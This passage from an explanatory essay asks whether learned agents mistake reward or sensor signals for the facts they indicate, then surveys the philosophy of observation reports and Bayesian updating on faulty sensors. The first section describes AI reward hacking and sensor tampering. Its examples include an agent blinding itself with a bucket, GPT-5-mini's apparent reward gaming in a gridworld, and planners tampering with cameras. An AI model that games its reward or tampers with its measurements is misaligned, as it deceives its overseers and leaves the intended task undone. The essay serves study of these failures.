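# Whether learned agents mistake observed reward or sensor signals for the facts they indicate

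## What is the difference between a signal and the fact it indicates?

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule acquired in training rather than one written by a programmer. Game-playing programs, warehouse robots and language models that write and run code can all be learned agents. They receive signals, such as camera images, sensor readings, outputs of software tools, test results, and the numerical scores that researchers call rewards, but have no direct access to the facts their designers care about. Designers choose these signals because they usually indicate something worth knowing. For example, a passing test usually means that the code works, but a test can also pass on broken code. An agent that relies on the test may then form a false belief or pursue the wrong goal.

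Suppose a warehouse robot has to put a parcel on a shelf. A fixed camera faces the shelf, and a program checks each image, giving the robot a reward of 1 if the image shows a parcel on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The image is the signal, and the fact it indicates is that a parcel is on the shelf. The designer wants the parcel to be on the shelf, and uses the image only because there is no way to reward the robot for that directly.

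### Agents, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that make an agent more likely to repeat actions that brought high reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes the process as a turn-based game. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. The state is the full condition of the environment at that step, including where the parcel is, whether the lights are on, and what hangs in front of the lens. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the camera image and whatever the robot's gripper registers. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

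The usual mathematical model for an agent that never sees the state directly is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has sets of states, actions and possible observations. It specifies the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and the probability of each observation o once the environment is in s′. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. An agent that plans well in such a model keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state given the history of actions and observations. After a clear image, the robot might give a total probability of 0.97 to the states with a parcel on the shelf and 0.03 to the rest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents, applies this model to tool-using software agents, treating the outputs of their tools as the observations.

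That survey writes the reward as a function of the state and the action, which is common in work on POMDPs. For the question at hand the formula assumes the problem away. Majha and colleagues point out that in the real world a reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that something can corrupt the observation. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, therefore keep two functions apart. In the warehouse they are:

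- R(o) = 1 if the image o shows a parcel on the shelf, and 0 otherwise.
- R*(s) = 1 if the state s has a parcel on the shelf, and 0 otherwise.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the reward the agent receives the observed reward, R(o), and the reward the designer has in mind the intended reward, R*(s). Training uses only R(o). Outside artificial test worlds, nobody can compute R*(s), so the designer relies on a sensor, such as a camera.

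### Three ways to mistake the image for the parcel

Suppose the shelf is empty, but a photograph of the shelf with a parcel on it hangs in front of the lens. Then R(o) is 1 and R*(s) is 0. "The robot mistakes the signal for the fact" could describe at least three different machines here.

Here, a robot "believes" that the shelf holds a parcel if the internal estimate that guides its actions assigns this a high probability. It "wants" something if it chooses actions based on whether it predicts they will bring that thing about. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training affects an AI's motives, uses "motivation" in much the same way, as a model of how inputs lead to outputs. It does not claim that the machine contains a part with the same structure as that model.

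A robot whose goal is to have a parcel on a shelf can stop work while the shelf is empty if a photograph makes it believe the parcel is there. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) gives an exact account of this kind of error. The robot in the paper works out its position from the strength of the signals it receives from three towers. It assumes that each tower transmits at a fixed strength c, so that at distance d it should measure c/(1 + d²). A robot that assumes a strength of 100 and stands 3 units from a tower should measure 10. If an opponent raises the tower's strength to 200, the robot measures 20 and computes a distance of 2. An opponent who controls all three towers can steer the robot to a place the opponent chooses while the robot estimates that it is at its goal.

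Medici and colleagues call this an illusion, meaning an internal state that is plausible but does not correspond to reality. A state is plausible if some real position would fit all the readings, given the robot's model of the world. If three readings fit no single position, the robot has no estimate, and that failure would at least be noticeable. A well-aligned photograph passes the same test, because a real parcel could have produced the same image. Their work defines a belief error precisely, but it does not show how often trained agents make one, because their robot follows programmed rules and learns nothing.

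A robot whose goal is for its camera to show a parcel may know that the shelf is empty and still have no reason to act if the camera shows a parcel. Majha and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt, and so gains by closing its eyes. Closing its eyes gives the robot no grounds for believing that the dirt has gone, but it can prefer to keep them closed without believing this.

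*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that keeps knowledge and aim in separate components. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may well contain the information that a camera no longer shows the truth, but the planner picks the action anyway because it scores the recording. The paper's example, which *Core assumptions of ELK* quotes, is a vault that protects a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might keep the diamond safe or swap it for a fake. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that a system can have the right information and still act on the signal.

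A robot driven by habit is not pursuing either the fact or the signal. *The behavioral selection model* borrows the example of a trash-collecting AI whose rule is roughly to run a particular grabbing movement if the trash detector fires near the middle of the visual field. A warehouse robot's rule might be "when the gripper is full and there is a gap ahead, extend the arm and let go". This rule responds to a parcel in the gripper, but it does not represent a parcel on the shelf, or an image of one, as a result to bring about. The essay gives a reason to doubt that a capable agent would consist only of such rules. They do badly in new situations that no rule covers, so varied training should favour more general motives. However, the essay also says that the incentives in training may not vary enough for this to happen.

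While the camera is accurate, the three robots act alike. R(o) equals R*(s) in every state that training visits, so a policy that ranks actions by the image chooses the same deliveries as one that ranks them by the parcel, and so does a good enough set of habits. After a thousand deliveries each robot has collected a thousand units of reward, so an algorithm that works only from actions and rewards cannot tell them apart. *The behavioral selection model* makes the general point that quite different motives can do equally well in training and lead to different behaviour later. These motives need not be equally likely, since other influences, such as a bias in training toward simple rules, may favour one over another.

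The photograph is where they can separate, though not as quickly as one might think.

| | Someone else hangs the photograph over an empty shelf | The gripper then sweeps the shelf and closes on air | The photograph lies on the floor within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel-seeking robot | Stops, because its estimate is that the job is done | Revises its estimate and fetches a parcel | Leaves it, since hanging it puts no parcel on the shelf |
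| Image-seeking robot | Stops, because the image is already right | Still does nothing | Hangs it, if it can predict the effect and that is easier than a delivery |
| Habit-driven robot | Stops if a gap in the image sets off its habit; carries on if a parcel in the loading bay does | Changes nothing, unless touch is one of its triggers | Leaves it, unless that movement earned reward before |

In the first column, all three may stop. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite positioning that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. To an observer, it would look just like the robot described by Medici and colleagues, which stops in the wrong place because its position estimate is wrong. How an agent responds to evidence that the signal is false is more informative. Even this test can mislead, because an agent's beliefs and aims can vary separately.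 A parcel-seeking robot that trusts its camera far more than its gripper will keep doing nothing, as an image-seeking robot would. An image-seeking robot may also be wrong about the shelf, and the error doesn't reduce its reward.

In one of the simulated grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward counts the plants that look watered, while a hidden score counts those that are. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent with the bucket over its head sees every plant as watered. Leike and colleagues write that the agent then "interprets" the plants as watered, which suggests that it holds a false belief. But an agent that maximised reward would go to the bucket whether or not it had that belief, so going there doesn't show that the agent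 is mistaken.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models in a text version of this world. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, a gap consistent with use of the bucket. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available actions but did not explain the objective or the reward, so the scores alone don't show why the gap arose. In another of these worlds, the hidden score penalises agents that avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score there, 41.27 against an observed reward of −1.64, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motives, says that people often fail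 to separate such behaviour from the motives behind it, which could include seeking reward, wanting to appear successful, or a patchwork of smaller drives.

### Tampering, spoofing and hacking

Three common terms classify acts by what happens to the signal and who does it, but they don't specify which of the three robots performed the act.

Reward tampering is interference by the agent with the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues include in that process both the program that computes the reward and the mechanism that feeds it sensory data, and they treat the two cases separately. If the robot hangs the photograph itself, it is tampering with the sensory data. This kind of tampering is hard to define because the camera still works correctly with a photograph in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the link between the observation and the features of the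 state that matter to the task, here the presence of a parcel on the shelf. Some variation in that link is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and sees something else. Tampering pushes the link outside the range that the designer intended, so a physical description of the warehouse isn't enough to determine whether an act counts as tampering.

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report something false, whoever does it. A thief who steals the parcel and hangs the photograph to hide the theft has spoofed the camera. If the robot hangs the photograph, the act is also reward tampering. Medici and colleagues cite attacks on motion sensors, laser and radar rangefinders, and satellite navigation, including a design for a spoofer that would make a hostile drone crash.

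Reward hacking is broader than tampering. It means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, with or without tampering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. A stand-in is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Hacking without tampering would be possible if the warehouse program instead gave a reward each time a parcel newly appeared on the shelf, to encourage deliveries. The robot could then collect reward all day by lifting one parcel off and putting it back. Every image would be accurate, and the fault would lie in the rule that turns images into reward. Leike and colleagues built a boat race with the same flaw. The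 boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so shuttling back and forth over one tile earns as many points as sailing the course. DeepMind (2020) calls this kind of behaviour "specification gaming" and compares it to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers.

The terminology varies. Everitt and colleagues do not count exploiting a badly written reward rule as "reward tampering". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) narrows the term further, to changes in the reward function or its calculation, and calls interference with sensors "measurement tampering". *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to make results look good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,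 2026) groups all of these behaviors under reward hacking and sorts them into four levels, from padding an answer with extra words at the lowest to rewriting tests and exploiting camera angles at the highest.

The older word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits it to direct interference with the reward number on its way into the learning algorithm. That post also proposes that all tampering amounts to "not caring about the real world", whereas exploiting a bad rule means caring about the world in the wrong way. Its description of tampering fits the image-seeking robot, but not a habit-driven robot that once knocked the photograph into place by accident, received a reward, and has repeated the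 movement ever since.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two behaviors that share that name. The first is exploiting a faulty reward during training, and the second, which the paper calls task gaming, is cheating on a task described to the model in words. For example, a robot controlled by a language model might be told "put the parcel on the shelf, the camera will check" and instead hang a photograph of the parcel on the shelf in front of the camera, even if it had never been trained with that camera or rewarded for that task.

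## Do observation reports give certainty about external facts?

The photograph over the empty shelf fools the parcel-seeking robot because the same image is consistent with both an empty shelf and one holding a parcel. Philosophers argued about this problem in humans long before such robots existed, mostly by debating observation reports, which are statements of what someone observed. A report can be about the experience ("it looks as if there is a parcel on the shelf") or about the world ("there is a parcel on the shelf"). If reports about the world could be certain, a signal would sometimes establish the fact it indicates. Most of the philosophers below thought that no report about the world is certain. They disagreed about whether reports about experience can be certain and whether knowledge requires certainty about anything.

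### Lewis on what is given

C. I. Lewis developed in detail the view that we can be certain of our experience but not of external facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains that he found three elements in perceptual knowledge: the immediate data of sense, a concept such as "table", and the act of interpreting the data by means of the concept. He called the data "the given", which is what remains of ordinary perception after removing everything that could conceivably be mistaken.

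On Lewis's account, "there is a doorknob in front of me" amounts to an endless set of predictions about experience. One is that if I seem to see a doorknob, and seem to reach out and grasp it, I will probably seem to feel something hard and round. Since there are always more predictions to test, no number of successful tests makes the statement certain, although a few can make it certain enough to act on. "I seem to see a doorknob" predicts nothing, so no later experience can count against it. A speaker can lie about how things seem but, according to Lewis, cannot be wrong about it. He declined to call this awareness "knowledge" because there is no possible error to contrast it with.

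This certainty extends only to reports about experience. Gift (1960), in *Sense, Certainty and Signaling*, discusses Lewis's example of a flight of granite steps. Someone who says "I see what looks like granite steps" is not committed to there being any steps. In Lewis's words, such language "neither asserts any objective reality of what appears nor denies any". Lewis treats memory the same way. I can be certain that I seem to remember locking the door, but not that I locked it. Every report about the doorknob, the steps or the lock is only probable.

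Roderick Chisholm, a student of Lewis's, doubted that statements about objects have even these probable consequences for experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that someone with permanently anaesthetised fingertips could reach for a doorknob in front of them and feel nothing hard and round. Lewis answered that the prediction was only probable, and that adding a fact about the fingertips can change the probability. W. V. Quine concluded instead that a statement about an object has consequences for experience only together with other statements about the observer and the conditions. Quine's point applies to the warehouse robot, because "There is a parcel on the shelf" leads it to expect pressure on the gripper only if the gripper's touch sensor works.

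### Must something be certain for anything to be probable?

"If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," Lewis wrote in 1946. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) traces the argument to his 1929 book, *Mind and the World Order*. Lewis thought that calling a statement probable is short for calling it probable given some other statement. If that other statement is itself only probable, it needs a third, and so on. He multiplied the probabilities along the chain. If each statement has a probability of 0.9 given the next, two links give 0.81, three give 0.73, and an endless chain gives zero. Lewis found it absurd that every ordinary belief should have probability zero, so he concluded that the chain must end in something certain. For beliefs about the world, his candidate was the given.

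Hans Reichenbach, the leading member of a Berlin group close to the Vienna Circle, argued with Lewis about this from 1930 until 1952. He rejected certainty about physical things in *Impressions and the External World*, a chapter of his *Experience and Prediction* (1938). When a thermometer reads 15°C, the temperature of the room is uncertain because the instrument may be bad. Reichenbach thought it was also uncertain that the mercury had reached the line, because a thermometer is a physical object like a table. Anyone who says "there was a table in my room at 7:15" implies predictions, for instance that a book placed on it would not have dropped. Without those predictions, the thing in view might have been an image thrown by a concave mirror. Even if the book fell, that would not prove the table was unreal, since the book might be the illusion.

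Reichenbach provisionally accepted the weaker claim "at least I see a table" as certain. He withdrew this just before *The Projective Construction of the World on the Concreta Basis*, a later chapter of the same book, where he held that people observe things and only infer that they have impressions. In his example, a walker at dusk sees a little man in a caftan waving his hand, then comes closer and finds a juniper bush with a branch moving in the wind. The walker first saw a man rather than a man-like patch of colour. Since impressions are inferred, statements about them are also only probable, and on this view all anyone has is "an elastic net of probability connections".

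Lewis, Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman debated the question at a symposium in December 1951 and published their papers the next year. Reichenbach's objection there was mathematical. Lewis's multiplication leaves out the chance that a statement is true even though the reason for it is false. The rule of total probability includes both possibilities:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

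Let A be "there is a parcel on the shelf" and B "the camera image is live". Lewis counted only the first product, which covers the case where the image is live. But if someone has hung a photograph in front of the lens, there may still be a parcel on the shelf, and the second product counts that case. Atkinson and Peijnenburg report that Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis, however, doubted that adding the second product would help, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless regress could converge on anything but zero. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without having answered.

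### A chain with no end and a definite value

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof. Take an endless chain of statements in which each is supported by the next. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.2 if it is false. Write P₀ for the probability of the statement at issue, P₁ for that of the reason for it, and so on. The rule of total probability gives

P₀ = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.2 × (1 − P₁) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P₁.

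The same equation holds one step further along, so 0.2 + 0.7 × P₂ can replace P₁. Continuing in this way as far as the nth reason gives

P₀ = 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.7ⁿ × Pₙ.

The only unknown left is Pₙ, the probability of the most distant reason. Its multiplier, 0.7ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the remaining terms form a geometric series that adds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The table compares this with Lewis's calculation.

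| Links in the chain | Lewis's product, with the last reason true | Full rule, last reason true | Full rule, last reason false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After twenty links, it hardly matters whether the last reason is true, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg call "fading foundations". Their example is a bacterium, Barbara, who has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.02 if her mother did not. The probability that Barbara has the trait is also two thirds, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about the first bacterium in her line.

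There are exceptions. If each statement is impossible whenever its reason is false, the 0.2 becomes 0 and the answer is zero, as Lewis said. The result also fails if, along the chain, each reason quickly enough comes close to guaranteeing the statement before it, and that statement comes close to being impossible without it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg work out one such chain, in which the distant end keeps half its weight however long the chain grows. In an earlier paper, *Probability without certainty* (2005), they accept that Lewis's reasoning suits some situations better, but call Reichenbach's position the general one. They see Reichenbach's position as a threat to foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs rest on basic beliefs that need no support from others.

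The result refutes Lewis's claim that a regress of probabilities always ends at zero, so his argument for certainty fails. It doesn't show that reports of experience are uncertain, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also doesn't address another of Lewis's worries, which Gift quotes, that logical relations among beliefs are not "a scintilla of evidence" for them unless some of the beliefs have support from elsewhere. The calculation assumes the values 0.9 and 0.2. In Barbara's case they come from experiments, and so from observation, but the same numbers attached to an endless chain of invented claims about dragons would also give 0.67. Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, accordingly argues that a foundationalist can accept such chains.

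Beliefs about the world do seem to need some input from the world. Goodman's 1952 paper "Sense and Certainty" is more useful than the mathematics for deciding whether that input has to be certain. Goodman proposed that some statements need only be credible at first, not certain, and can lose that credibility if they conflict with enough others. A chain of reasons could then stop at a report that is believable but open to correction. Lewis had allowed something similar for memory, holding that seeming to remember a past event makes it credible without further proof that memory works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Chisholm thought this prepared the way for giving ordinary perceptual beliefs the same standing.

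Gift focuses on another part of Goodman's paper, which distinguishes what makes a report true from what makes it credible. Suppose someone predicts at noon that a red patch will be in view at five past. At five past, someone reports "there is now a red patch". By Goodman's definition, this report is true exactly when the earlier prediction was a "genuine signal" of the patch, even though the report itself predicts nothing. Goodman hoped this would define truth for reports of experience without making them immune to error. Lewis objected that a belief needs justification now, which something still in the future can't provide. Gift replies, fairly, that Goodman was defining truth, not justification.

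### The dispute over protocol sentences

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, had a similar argument twenty years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), the group met under Moritz Schlick from 1924 to 1936, and its members disagreed with each other more than their reputation suggests. One disagreement was over "protocol sentences", the records of observation against which scientists test their theories. A. J. Ayer's anthology *Logical Positivism* includes English versions of several papers from that debate.

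In 1932 Rudolf Carnap held that a protocol sentence cannot be rejected, because it is where inquiry starts. He thought the words "I am now excited" were beyond correction when used as a protocol sentence, but that other evidence could overturn them when they were used as a scientific sentence about the state of the speaker's body. When a psychologist prints "I was excited", Carnap said, readers should treat the words as they would the movement of a voltmeter needle, as a physical event from which they infer something else. This inference is easy to overlook because the sign and the state of affairs have the same wording. Readers of a program's output can overlook it in the same way when the program prints "parcel on shelf".

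Otto Neurath, the Circle's social scientist, denied that any sentence is safe from rejection. He gave this as a complete protocol sentence:

Otto's protocol at 3:17: [At 3:16 Otto said to himself: (at 3:15 there was a table in the room perceived by Otto)].

The innermost part concerns what Otto perceived, the middle part what he thought, and the outer part what he put on record. Each can go wrong separately. Otto may have perceived a bird, said so to himself, and deliberately written "table". Neurath insisted on the observer's name and a word for perceiving, which rules out "now a red circle". A sentence that includes a person and an act of perception already contains interpretation, so it cannot be the raw starting point that Carnap wanted. *Otto Neurath on the Structure of Protocol Sentences* (2006) shows that scholars still disagree about the purpose of the nested form, but the form suits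 machines well. A warehouse log could read: "Entry at 3:17: [at 3:16 the image program classified: (at 3:15 a parcel on the shelf, recorded by camera 4)]". The log, the program and the camera can each fail while the other two work.

Neurath argued that observation reports can be withdrawn, using the example of a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that there was nothing in the room but a table, and with his right that there was nothing in it but a bird. We can't keep both reports. Neurath argued that if a scientist sometimes has to drop a report because it contradicts another report, he may also drop one because it contradicts a well-tested body of laws. He imagined a sorting machine that rings a bell when someone feeds it a sentence that conflicts with the rest. The operator must then either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.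 Neurath thought it made no difference whose sentence it was, and he was ready to discard one of his own reports in favour of one of Kalon's.

In his 1934 reply, Schlick accepted that a written report is a hypothesis, since the observer may have lied or hallucinated, or the printer may have made an error. But he rejected consistency as the only test of truth. By that test, a fairy tale without contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. A set of conflicting statements can also be made consistent in several ways, by dropping different ones, so some other test is needed to choose which to keep. Schlick wrote that he would keep his own observations ("What I see, I see!") even if all the books and teachers in the world agreed with one another and contradicted them.

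By this Schlick meant what he called a *Konstatierung*, or affirmation, which, unlike a written report, lasts only as long as the experience. Suppose an astronomer calculates that a star will appear exactly behind the cross wire of a telescope, looks, and finds it there. On Schlick's view, the astronomer cannot doubt at that moment that the prediction has come true. Schlick compared affirmations to statements that are true by definition, because in both cases understanding the statement is enough to see that it is true. To understand "here, now, these two points coincide", a person has to attend to what the words refer to, and in doing so has already checked it. Once the astronomer writes the words down, "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything, and the written statement is an ordinary, fallible protocol. Affirmations can therefore complete the test of a prediction, but they cannot serve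 as a foundation for further science.

Schlick had the stronger argument about fairy tales. Neurath could answer that science starts from reports that people have actually made, but that answer relies on where a report came from, which was Schlick's point. Still, the certainty Schlick claimed for affirmations is of little use. An affirmation is gone before anyone can use it as a premise, so whatever the astronomer does next relies on memory or a notebook. An affirmation also doesn't make the external fact certain, because a flaw in the lens could produce the same coincidence of star and wire. According to Schlick, Carnap later gave up his own position and treated the choice of protocol sentences as a matter of decision.

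### Sellars against the given

In *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm states the doctrine that Lewis and others shared as two theses. The first is that a person's knowledge is a structure that rests as a whole on its own foundation, and the second is that this foundation consists at least partly of the apprehension of appearances. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this doctrine in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the source of the phrase "the myth of the given".

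A foundation of this kind has to support other beliefs without needing to be supported or learned. Sellars argued that nothing in experience can do both. Even a baby can have a bare sensation of green without learning anything, but the sensation makes no claim, so it can't be a reason for thinking that something is true. The thought that something looks green does make a claim and could be a reason, but a person can have that thought only after learning what green is. That takes a good deal of knowledge about the external world: how things look in good light, what good light is, and how to recognize it.

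Lewis had run into this difficulty himself. In 1929 he described the given as "ineffable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how something that is neither true nor false could be the ultimate premise of anything. Lewis later introduced statements such as "I seem to see" to fill the gap. Sellars explained such statements with a story about John, who sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric light. John tells a friend that a tie is green, but when the friend takes it outside, it is blue in daylight. After several such mistakes, John learns to say that the tie "looks green" indoors. He is making the same claim as before but withholding his endorsement of it, rather than reporting a new and safer kind of fact. So "looks green" is safe because it commits the speaker to less, and nobody could learn to say it without first being able to say "is green".

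Sellars also held that a report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things. Many philosophers reject this requirement, because small children and animals seem to know things by perception without any opinion about their own reliability. But the main argument doesn't depend on the requirement. Sellars accepted that people can be quite sure how things look to them. He denied only that this certainty comes before all other knowledge and supports the rest.

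### Evidence that includes the fact

Lewis and Schlick both assumed that someone who sees a real parcel and someone who sees a perfect photograph of one have the same evidence, and that the difference between the two cases lies outside the observers. The criticisms so far are consistent with this assumption, but John McDowell and Timothy Williamson reject it.

McDowell's view, which he set out in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982), is a form of disjunctivism. The name comes from its either-or account of appearances. When it appears to someone that there is a parcel on the shelf, either the fact that a parcel is there is showing itself to that person, or it merely seems so. The two cases need not share some inner item, such as an image in the mind, that serves as the evidence in both. In the good case the person's reason for believing in the parcel is that they see that it is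 there, and nobody can see that a parcel is there unless it is. (What makes a state of mind about the parcel at all, and not about the light reaching the eye, is a further question.)

Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), proposed that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, all evidence is true. If I know that a parcel is on the shelf, then that fact is part of my evidence, and its probability on my evidence is 1. This isn't certainty in Lewis's sense, because I could lose the knowledge tomorrow by learning that someone has been hanging photographs in the warehouse, and the probability would then fall below 1.

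The standard objection is that the person can't always tell the good case from the bad one. Someone looking at a perfect photograph of a parcel feels just as sure, gives the same reasons and acts the same way as someone looking at a real parcel. It seems odd to say that one of them has much better evidence, and hard to see how a difference that neither can detect could guide either of them.

Defenders answer that a dreamer's inability to tell that he is dreaming doesn't imply that someone awake can't tell that she is awake. Williamson also turns the objection against Lewis and Schlick. He describes a person who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so slowly that they notice no change from one moment to the next. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they are able to know it. Knowledge requires some margin for error, so if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must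 still feel cold a moment later. But then they can know it at that moment too, and so must feel cold at the next. Repeating this reasoning implies that they still feel cold at noon. Since they don't, there must be moments when they feel cold and are in no position to know it. If this is right, people can't always tell even how they feel, so an account that restricts evidence to experience also leaves them sometimes unable to tell what evidence they have. Critics dispute the margin for error, particularly for feelings, because feeling cold may not be so easy to separate from judging that one feels cold.

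The objection still has some force when the question is what to do. On Williamson's account, the person facing the photograph has evidence that there appears to be a parcel, which makes a parcel likely, but doesn't know that this is all the evidence they have. The difficulty is greater for a machine. The robot computes its belief state from the image it receives, so if the photograph is good enough, it computes the same belief state as it would from a real parcel. An engineer therefore can't program it to use the fact that a parcel is there when one is, and to use only the image otherwise.

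### What each would make of the camera

Suppose a guard watches the warehouse monitor and sees a parcel on the shelf. Lewis would say she can be certain that she seems to see a parcel, but that the parcel's presence is only probable, and becomes more probable if the robot's gripper meets resistance. Schlick would say she is certain only while she looks, and that what she writes in the log a moment later is a hypothesis. In 1932, Carnap would have let her keep her protocol sentence whatever happened, while treating "there is a parcel on the shelf" as open to revision.

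Suppose an operator sees a parcel on a monitor and logs it. Neurath would want the entry to include her name and the time. If the gripper then closed on air, he would let her either delete the entry or conclude that the gripper was broken. Reichenbach would assign probabilities to the parcel, the image on the monitor and her impression of it. Goodman would treat her report as credible at first and let later conflicts reduce its credibility. Richard Jeffrey's rule fits both Reichenbach's and Goodman's views, since it lets evidence change a belief without first becoming certain. For Sellars, she can report a parcel because she knows how cameras and parcels usually behave. If she retreats to "it looks like a parcel", she has only withdrawn part of her claim.

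For McDowell and Williamson, the evidence a guard gets from watching a shelf through a camera depends partly on what is on the shelf. If a parcel is there and the camera is working, she may see, or know, that it is there, assuming that people can see things through a camera. The parcel's presence is then part of her evidence. If a photograph of a parcel hangs in front of the lens, she has only the appearance of a parcel, and she may be unable to discover this from her chair.

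## How should an agent update on a signal that may be false?

The guard at the monitor and the robot in the aisle must each decide from a picture how confident to be that a parcel is on the shelf, and revise that confidence when more evidence arrives. Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, has a standard rule for this called conditioning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule in steps. The agent starts with a probability for each possibility it is considering. When it learns a proposition E, it gives probability zero to every possibility in which E is false. It then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. For any hypothesis H, the result is

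new P(H) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Conditioning on E gives E a probability of 1 and every possibility in which E is false a probability of zero, which no later conditioning can raise. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditions on the result of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported a measurement. If she can change her mind only by conditioning, she stays certain of the wrong result whatever she learns. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this way of updating assumes the agent is perfectly sensitive to E, so that it always updates on E when E is true and never does when E is false.

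The best-known argument for conditioning makes a similar assumption. An agent that plans to update in some other way will accept a series of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. Rescorla points out in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that the familiar versions of this argument apply only when the agent becomes certain of something true, so they leave out false signals. He has since extended the argument to cover certainty about falsehoods, but the extended version shows only how to reason consistently from a false belief, not how to avoid one.

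### Conditioning on the parcel or on the picture

When an image of a parcel arrives, the robot could condition on "there is a parcel on the shelf" or on "the camera shows a parcel". If it conditions on the first, it stays certain of the parcel even if its gripper then closes on air. The second makes it certain only of what the camera shows, so it still has to work out how probable a parcel is. An agent in a POMDP updates its belief state in the second way.

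Suppose that the shelf holds a parcel half the time. When there is a parcel, the camera shows one 99% of the time (its hit rate), and when the shelf is empty, it shows one 2% of the time (its false alarm rate). Then

P(parcel given image) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.98.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the camera is stuck and shows a parcel whatever is on the shelf. A photograph in front of the lens would have the same effect. If there is a parcel, the chance of getting the image is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1, or 0.991. If the shelf is empty, it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.118, about six times the false alarm rate of a working camera. Given the image, the probability of a parcel is then 0.991/(0.991 + 0.118), or about 0.89.

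A second image of a parcel from the same camera raises the probability that the parcel is there only to about 0.91. A working camera would show a parcel on an empty shelf twice in a row with probability 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02), but a stuck camera would do so every time. A robot that ignores the possible fault treats the two images as independent and reaches 0.9996.

After that, more images of a parcel from the same camera lower the probability that a parcel is there. A working camera misses one parcel in a hundred, so a long run without a miss suggests that the camera is stuck. If a working camera's misses are independent, the probability of a parcel is 0.81 after 100 such images in a row and 0.51 after 500. After 500, the robot should be 97% sure that the camera is stuck.

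A second camera is much more useful. If it has the same error rates, including a 10% chance of being stuck, and fails independently of the first, one image from each camera gives a probability of about 0.99. A 2% chance that an intruder has fooled both at once would lower the probability to 0.97.

The choice of proposition matters most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the robot gets two images from one camera and then its gripper closes on air. The gripper closes on air 95% of the time when the shelf is empty and, because it sometimes misses, 5% of the time when there is a parcel.

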